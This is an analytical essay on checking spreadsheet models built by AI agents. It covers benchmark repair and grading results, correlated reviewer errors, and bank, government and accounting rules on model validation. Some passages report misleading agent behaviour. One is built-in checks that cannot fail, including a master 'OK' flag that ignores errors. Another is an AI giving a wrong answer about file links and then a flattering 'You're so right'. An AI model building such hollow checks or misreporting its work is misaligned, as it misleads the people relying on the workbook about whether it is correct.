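Complete repair is a strict standard, since an error left in one unimportant cell is enough to fail it. But a partial repair can be worse than none. Suppose the model of the five payments has both the faulty exponent and a total that leaves out year five. It shows 348.69, so a buyer asked to pay 400 correctly declines. If an agent fixes only the total, the model shows 416.99 and the buyer accepts a bad deal.

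Claude corrected 87% of the cells with wrong signs, its best result, but only 40% of those with hardcoded values and 18% of those with formulas that displayed an Excel error such as `#REF!`. A `#REF!` error is easy to see, but repairing it means working out which cell the formula used to refer to, possibly on another sheet. GPT-5.2 was better than Claude at correcting double counting, by 57% to 40%, so using a different model as the reviewer may have some value.

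The scores date from March 2026, and the official leaderboard from Ma and colleagues lists nothing newer. When it launched its K3 model in July, Kimi (2026) published overall scores for six newer models. They ranged from 28.1% to 34.8%, all below the 34.9% that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored across all types of task. But Kimi ran the models in different software, which can affect the scores, and did not report debugging results separately, so it is unclear how much better the newest models are at repairing workbooks.

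### Grading with the answer at hand

AI systems look much more reliable when they grade workbooks for benchmarks. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and compared 1,152 of its verdicts on 12 workbooks with those of human experts. The judge agreed with the experts 96.4% of the time. It missed 11.1% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook had met.

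Most of the criteria were met, which makes the 96.4% agreement less impressive. The published rates imply that only about 220 of the 1,152 verdicts involved a real violation, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time.

The judge also did better on planted faults than on real ones. It missed only 3.4% of the clear violations that the researchers introduced into good workbooks. Other studies that rely on planted errors may also overstate how well AI reviewers catch real ones.

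Ordinary software checked whether the figures were right by comparing each workbook's answers with the experts' correct ones. The AI judge assessed only other matters, such as whether the row labels were clear. A reviewer of a newly built model has no list of correct answers, and could get one only by redoing most of the work.

A task from GDP.xlsx illustrates the difference. Among other things, the user asks which codes in a health survey indicate that a patient has been housebound for more than four weeks. The AI judge has a list of the eight correct codes and can look for them in the answer. Without that list, a reviewer has to search the file and can't easily rule out a ninth. One agent that tried the task left out some of the eight. Even the best agent that Garre and colleagues tested failed most of its attempts across the whole benchmark, so an AI reviewer may well misread a workbook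 when checking someone else's work.

Poeltl and colleagues found no evidence that an AI judge favours workbooks made by its own model, which is a common worry. When they regraded 303 workbooks with Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge, the score gap between the agents running on GPT-6 Astra and on Fable 5.1 hardly changed. Fable 5.1 gave slightly lower scores on average than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Checks that cannot fail

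Agents often build checks into their workbooks, but some of these checks test almost nothing. In one MBABench-2.0 task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those five years, which is true of any average.

Suppose past sales were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the forecast is their average, 100. If someone types the last figure as 1,200, the forecast jumps to 316. The check still passes, because 316 is within the range of past sales, which now runs from 80 to 1,200. Comparing the forecast with something outside the calculation, such as the company's order book, might have revealed the mistake.

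A workbook may also have a master flag, a single cell that reports whether all the checks have passed. Grok 4.6 wrote this one:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts the cells that show "FAIL" and displays "OK" if there are none. But if a check breaks, its cell shows an error such as `#VALUE!`. The formula doesn't count errors, so it still displays "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found this problem in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

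A safer flag would count the checks that pass. If all 24 cells from D7 to D30 contain a check that shows "OK" when it succeeds, the formula should require 24 of them:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=24,"OK","FAIL")`

An expert could spot the faulty flag quickly. A non-expert is more likely to see "OK" at the top of the workbook and stop looking, so a check like this can do more harm than no check.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

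A separate reviewer adds more than a self-check only if it makes different mistakes from the builder. Likewise, a second reviewer helps only if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new and together they still miss 20%.

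In their health economics study, Ribes and colleagues report how many errors at least one round of AI review found, how many at least two rounds found, and how often all three rounds agreed. These totals can be used to work out how many rounds found each error. Comparing that result with what independent rounds would give at a 20% miss rate gives an estimate of the overlap when the same AI model reviews a workbook repeatedly.

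| Rounds that found the error | Expected if independent | Actual number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 36.9 | 51 |
| Two | 27.6 | 7 |
| One | 6.9 | 6 |
| None | 0.6 | 8 |

On average, any two rounds both missed 10 of the 72 errors (14%), compared with the 4% expected if the reviews were independent. About 70% of the errors missed by one round were also missed by another. Requiring two of the three rounds to agree detected 58 errors, almost the same number as a single round. Following up everything that any round flagged would have found 64, but would also have meant checking more false alarms.

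Repeating the review helped more in the workbook that contained all 72 errors, where the three rounds together found 51. Claude may have missed some of those errors because there were so many. Another round can catch errors missed this way, but it does little for errors the model never recognises.

The MBABench-2.0 judge's mistakes seem to have been more random. It gave the same verdict in all three runs 90.0% of the time, close to the 89.7% that the researchers expected if its mistakes were independent. Repeated runs may therefore be a good way to check labels and layout but a poor way to check whether a believable figure is right.

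Using a different AI model should reduce the overlap, but it won't remove it. In the daily forecasting task, seven of the 20 agents misread the question about share capital in the same way and gave the same wrong figure. If one of those seven had built the financial model and one of the other 19, chosen at random, had answered the same question as a check, there would have been a 32% chance (6 in 19) that it confirmed the wrong figure.

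### Making the second check more independent

One remedy is to write the tests from only the contract or other source documents, before the agent builds the model. For the five payments, one test might require the first payment to be worth less than 100 today. Such tests can't copy a mistake from the workbook because the workbook doesn't exist yet.

A second AI system could write the tests too, if it is given the documents but not the builder's plan. It might still misread the documents in the same way the builder did, and no test will cover a condition that its author didn't think of. None of these studies tried this approach, so it is unclear how many errors it would catch in agent-built workbooks. But it takes little effort, and a non-expert who knows the business can contribute some of the best tests.

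A more thorough remedy is to rebuild the workbook independently and compare the results. *SpreadsheetBench 2* used this method to check its tasks. Two experts who had not helped to create a task each solved it from the original instructions, and the team revised the task if their workbooks differed from the reference solution. This is expensive when people do it, but agents are much quicker.

Rebuilding is especially useful to a non-expert when the results differ. Someone who gets 379.08 from one agent and 416.99 from another can tell that something is wrong without reading a formula. They can ask both agents what they assumed about when the payments are made, and then check the contract.

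Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that a total is correct when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent gets the total wrong in 20 out of 100 financial models, and in 14 of those both give the same wrong total. Each agent is wrong alone in six models, so they disagree on 12 totals and agree on 88, of which 14 are wrong. A user who accepted only the totals both agents agreed on would still be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent alone.

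An experiment with a small AI model suggests that checking whether answers agree can help a little. In *SheetAlign* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026), the system produced four candidate workbooks for each task and chose one that matched at least one of the others, which raised accuracy on the original SpreadsheetBench from 30.4% to 32.8%. The four candidates came from two versions of the same model, so they probably shared many mistakes. Using more varied and capable agents might raise accuracy more.

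Formula checkers, which apply fixed rules instead of using a language model, fail in different ways from AI reviewers. They can find a formula that doesn't match its neighbours or a total that stops one row early, and they give the same result every time. In the five-payment model, a checker might well flag a total that leaves out year five. It would probably miss the faulty exponent, because all five formulas follow the same wrong pattern.

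Checking only that a formula runs is an even more limited test. For *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, Singha, Aboah Boateng and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that users had accepted on an Excel forum and ran them through a calculation engine. When they checked the examples by hand, they had to replace some formulas that ran without an error but did the wrong thing. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the generated programs ran successfully 98.6% of the time, but only 32.8% of the resulting workbooks were correct.

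Fixed rules also can't check many of the things that make a workbook reliable. Poeltl and colleagues used them for only 20 of their 129 criteria. One of the 20 was whether the answers were right, and the software could check this only because experts had already supplied the correct ones.

Giving the AI reviewer the source documents might be the most useful change, since many of the errors Claude missed in the health economics model were impossible to confirm from the workbook alone. With the contract for the five payments, the reviewer could find the 50 the buyer owes in year five. But adding more AI reviewers won't reveal that the payer can afford only 80 a year unless someone supplies the payer's accounts.

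## Who must check a model, and when a check is worth its cost

A reviewer sees the contract and the payer's accounts only if someone decides to provide them, and usually nothing requires that. Neither the United States nor Britain has a general rule that people must check a spreadsheet model before relying on it. The most detailed rules apply to banks, and the American ones became narrower in 2026.

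### American banks

For 15 years, American banks used SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowances for size. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so a bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date. The regulators also withdrew the handbook that examiners had used to inspect banks' models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

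The regulators now define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", so a budget that adds up costs is not a model. Discounting the five payments uses a financial theory but is hardly complex, so a bank could reasonably exclude it too. A company valuation based on a ten-year daily forecast would probably count.

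The guidance is less clear about workbooks built by an agent. In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from it because the technology is new and changing fast. They seem to mean AI systems that produce estimates themselves, not ordinary formulas that an agent writes in Excel, but they don't address the difference. A bank could try to use the footnote as an excuse not to validate an agent's workbook.

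For models that do count, the guidance describes "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who understand the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. Validation generally comes before the model's first use. If a bank can't wait, the regulators suggest telling everyone involved about the model's limitations and restricting its use or watching it more closely.

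The guidance is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats that the OCC does not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

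The OCC dealt with agents separately in November, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI, taken from a recent executive order. AI helped write the guide, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the guide creates no new requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may ask about.

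The main principle in OCC (2026) is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. Its example is a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps with "internal drafting". Like the second agent, one that builds workbooks moves no money, but a mistake in a workbook that prices a billion dollars of loans could cost far more than one bad transaction. A bank that follows the principle rather than the example would classify the agent by how people use its workbooks.

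State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks, alongside the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### British banks

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, has rules that cover more kinds of spreadsheet. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", including those a bank buys from outside.

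The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) includes methods based on mathematical theories in its definition of a model, and they need not be complex. Even the five discounted payments would count as a model, though a bank could check such a small one lightly. A workbook that only adds up costs belongs to a wider category that the PRA calls quantitative methods, which includes spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves. If these tools support business decisions, the PRA considers it good practice to test that they work correctly. An American bank could leave the workbook that adds up costs out of its model checks.

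The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is also stricter about who checks a model. Validators should have had no part in developing it and no stake in whether it is approved. The PRA's principles don't mention agents that build workbooks, but a trader who types the requests and accepts the results is presumably a developer, so somebody else has to validate the model. Each model also has an owner, whom the PRA describes as an individual accountable for its development and use, so an agent can't fill that role. A senior manager is accountable for the bank's whole system of managing models.

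These principles apply only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They do not cover credit unions or insurers. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), banks without that permission still have to assess their stress-test models, which estimate how they would cope in a crisis, against a separate set of principles. The Authority expects every firm it supervises, whatever its size, to manage the risks of its models.

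### Companies, governments and everyone else

Outside banking, the law mostly regulates an organisation's published figures. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its financial reports. Management must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

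An agent's workbook matters under the act when its results end up in the accounts, for example as an estimate of how many customers won't pay. The company then has to show that its controls would catch a serious error. The act does not define a model or specify who should check a spreadsheet, but having a second person review the workbook is an obvious way to meet this requirement. A workbook used only to decide how much to bid for a business is largely outside these duties, even if far more money depends on it. So are the workbooks of private firms, charities and councils.

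The British government wrote rules for its own models after the West Coast rail franchise failure. Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed the models that central government relied on. His 2013 report recommended that every business-critical model have appropriate quality assurance and a single senior person responsible for it. The Treasury's Aqua Book, first published in 2015, turned this into guidance that defines separate roles for commissioning an analysis, doing it and assuring its quality. It recommends more checking when more depends on the result.

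An agent-built workbook used to make a large spending decision would clearly fall under this guidance, because coverage depends on how officials use a model. A civil servant who commissioned the analysis, had an agent do it and approved the result would fill at least two of the three roles. But the guidance is for central government, so a local council does not have to follow it.

People who run smaller organisations still have general duties. Directors of British companies and trustees of charities must use reasonable care, and an English council must have an officer responsible for its financial affairs. A director who relies on an agent's workbook still has the duty of care. But none of these people has a list of which models need a check or what the check should include, and a charity with three staff has too few people to separate the roles.

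### ICAEW's checklist

Accountants have filled some of this gap with voluntary guidance. ICAEW's Financial Modelling Code sets out good practice for anyone who builds a model, such as separating inputs from calculations and keeping formulas consistent. In June 2026, ICAEW published a checklist for models that AI has built, with advice from Schnoor. It has 13 steps:

1. Make sure the workbook has all its main parts: a cover page, a summary, a page of assumptions, a page for managing scenarios, and clean supporting schedules.
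2. Look for hidden sheets, rows and columns. Ask the AI whether it added any, then look for yourself.
3. Look for links to other files, and remove any that the model doesn't need.
4. Check that colours or other formatting make it clear which cells are inputs and which are outputs.
5. Look for numbers typed inside formulas, which stop the model from updating properly.
6. Compare each formula across the months or years. AI often changes a formula partway through a forecast.
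7. Look for long or complicated formulas in the main statements.
8. Check that the balance sheet really balances, and that nobody has added a made-up figure to close a gap.
9. Check that the debt schedules are complete and that no debt falls below zero by mistake. Include the short-term borrowing that covers future cash shortages.
10. Check that the forecast respects physical limits. A company can't sell more than its factory can make.
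11. Check that depreciation is reasonable and doesn't reduce an asset's value by more than it should.
12. Look for major assets or liabilities that become negative for no good reason.
13. Check that the workbook has built-in checks, and that they work in every period of the forecast, not only the first year.

Asking the AI about a spreadsheet does not replace inspecting it. Schnoor describes an AI system that gave him a wrong answer about links to other files. It replied, "You're so right. How did I miss that?" when he pointed out that there were some.

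A careful non-expert could do several of these steps, such as finding hidden rows or negative assets. Judging whether a formula is too complicated or depreciation is reasonable takes more knowledge.

But a model could pass all 13 steps and still be wrong. The faulty exponent in the five-payment example would go undetected, even at step 6, because the model's formulas are consistent. The checklist also has no step for comparing the workbook with the contract or the original request, so it is better at finding faults in construction than misread instructions, which caused the largest share of wrong answers in MBABench-2.0. A reviewer who uses it should first read the source documents and write down what the model has to include.

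### What the sellers promise

In 2025, while testing the `=COPILOT` cell function, Microsoft told users to rely on Excel's own formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and not to use the function's output for "financial reporting, legal documents, or other high-stakes scenarios". Defector's *It Took Many Years And Billions Of Dollars, But Microsoft Finally Invented* quotes this warning and notes that calculation and record-keeping are two of the more common uses of Excel.

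Microsoft has since withdrawn the function, and the remaining agents write ordinary formulas. These give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI still leave the checking to their customers.

Software sellers have little financial reason to do otherwise. Their contracts commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid. Someone who loses £500,000 because of an error in a workbook is therefore unlikely to recover much of it from a company that charges a small monthly subscription.

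### When a check pays for itself

Where no rule requires a check, the person relying on the model has to decide whether to pay for one. A simple rule is that review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model contains a material error, *d* is the chance that the review finds it, *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *C* is the cost of the review. The table gives illustrative cases.

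| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Value of review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm makes an investment | 0.2 | 0.6 | £500,000 | £60,000 | £8,000 |
| An accountant checks a household budget | 0.2 | 0.6 | £300 | £36 | £150 |
| The household compares its budget with a bank statement | 0.2 | 0.4 | £300 | £24 | Ten minutes |
| A shop sets one month's prices | 0.2 | 0.6 | £5,000 | £600 | £8,000 |
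| The shop uses the same model for two years | 0.2 | 0.6 | £120,000 | £14,400 | £8,000 |
| A firm makes an investment, and others bear 96% of the loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | £20,000 | £2,400 | £8,000 |

The investing firm should pay for the review, which would be worth its cost for any potential loss above about £67,000. The household should skip the paid review and spend ten minutes checking the model against its bank statement.

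These numbers are guesses, apart from the 60%, which is close to the share of planted errors that human reviewers find. Nobody has measured *p* for agent-built models in real use, and the benchmarks don't separate material errors from harmless ones.

*L* is also easy to overstate, because it is the loss the error causes, not the amount of money involved. Suppose the five payments are £100,000 each and the seller wants £400,000. The faulty exponent leads the buyer to pay £400,000 for something worth £379,000, a loss of £21,000. With the same *p* and *d*, the chance of finding that error is worth only about £2,500, so an £8,000 review would not pay for itself even though the purchase costs £400,000.

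If the payer can afford only £80,000 a year, the contract is worth £303,000 and the buyer loses £97,000. A review with a 60% chance of discovering this would be worth about £11,600, but a reviewer who sees only the workbook would almost certainly miss it. The buyer would do better to spend the money on investigating the payer's finances than on checking the formulas.

The same rule applies to hiring more reviewers. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. For the investing firm, that 20-point improvement would be worth 0.2 × 0.2 × £500,000, or £20,000. Two more reviewers would cost £16,000, so hiring them would be only just worthwhile.

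A cheap AI review can also change whether an expert's review is worth its cost. Suppose the possible loss is £150,000, which makes an expert's review worth £18,000. If an AI system first finds half of the material errors and someone repairs them correctly, *p* falls to 0.1. The remaining errors are probably harder to find, so *d* might fall to 0.4. The expert's review is then worth only £6,000, less than its cost. For a possible loss of £500,000, it would still be worth £20,000. On these assumptions, AI review could replace the expert for medium-sized decisions but not for large ones. However, a non-expert might struggle with the repairs and so benefit much less from the AI review.

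Under the rule, a 12% chance of avoiding a £500,000 loss is worth the same as a certain £60,000. That suits a large company that makes many such decisions. A small firm that would be bankrupted by the loss should be willing to pay more than £60,000 for a review.

### Why the loss is hard to estimate

A model that isn't worth checking for one use can become worth checking if it is reused. The shop in the table has no reason to review a pricing model it will use for only one month, but over two years the same error costs 24 times as much. People usually reopen last month's file because it's there, without planning to keep it for two years, and nobody asks again whether it needs a review.

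The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators suggest that large banks keep track of models they consider immaterial and watch for conditions that could make them important. They also suggest further analysis when someone extends a model to a new use. A non-expert who makes a new workbook with an agent every few days is unlikely to keep track of them all, and a colleague who inherits one of the files may not know its intended use.

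A firm may also have too little reason to check a model when other people would bear most of the loss from an error. In the last row of the table, the firm bears only £20,000 of a £500,000 loss, so an £8,000 review is a waste of its money, even though the review is worth £60,000 to everyone together. A failing bank can hurt its depositors and other banks, which is one reason governments regulate banks so closely. An error in a council's model may mostly hurt residents and staff, but councils have no comparable rules.

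Holding someone accountable for the result can reduce this gap. If the manager who relies on the model stood to lose £100,000 of the £500,000, a review would be worth £12,000 to them, so they would have a reason to buy one. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews an AI system's output before anyone uses it (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

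They have a point about spreadsheets. A non-expert who must approve every workbook will approve the faulty exponent along with the rest, but one who is responsible for the outcome might hire someone who can find it. This also suggests that when the only person involved could not have found the mistake, the blame should fall on whoever chose to rely on the model without getting it checked. That seems fair for a company director with a budget for advice. It is much less fair for a junior employee whose manager supplied the agent and set a five o'clock deadline, and in that case the manager should answer for the error.

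### Does review use up the time saved?

A common objection is that an agent is pointless if an expert must then check everything it made. In *FrontierFinance*, people took an average of 18.3 hours to build a financial model, while GPT-5.4 took about one hour. An expert could need about 22 hours just to read a large model.

But a model built by a person needs a review too. If both reviews take the same time, the agent still saves about 17 hours. The objection is stronger when the person's model would have gone unreviewed, as most people's models probably would, because the agent then saves time only if the review takes less than about 17 hours. The experienced modeller who rebuilt published health economics models with Claude needed four to eight hours for the work. If other reviews took as long, the agent would still save about 9 to 13 hours.

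Agents can also make the review needlessly long. A workbook with 150,000 cells of nested formulas costs much more to check than a plain one that gives the same answer, so a user who expects to pay for a review should ask the agent for short formulas copied across each row. Requiring expert review of every workbook would still be a bad idea, because it would cost the household in the table £150 to save £36, and reviewers with too much to read would probably start approving workbooks without reading them.

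### Keeping agents to low-stakes work

Others would restrict what people use agents for. The consulting firm BCG advises finance departments to let staff build their own AI tools for analysis, such as spotting unusual transactions, but to keep externally reported figures in established accounting systems. It warns that unofficial AI-written code could spread through a company as spreadsheets did, and would be harder to notice "until something breaks".

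This advice is sensible for protecting a company's accounts, and it fits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act well, but it protects decisions less. Reinhart and Rogoff's averages, the rail franchise loans and Wellington's surplus posts were all analysis, which an accounting system would not have produced. The valuation of a takeover target is analysis too, and more money may depend on it than on any other spreadsheet a company makes.

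A limit based on the size of the decision would be better, but that size may not be clear when work starts. A person who asks an agent for a rough estimate on Monday may put the figure in an offer on Friday. The workbook looks equally finished on both days, and the agent was probably not told about the offer.

It may be more practical to restrict how people use unreviewed workbooks than to restrict building them. American regulators already suggest something similar for models that a bank needs before validation is complete. A small firm could record at the top of each workbook who has checked it, which version they checked and how large a decision it may support. Anyone who wanted to use the workbook for a larger decision would have to get it reviewed first, and could work out whether the decision was worth the fee.
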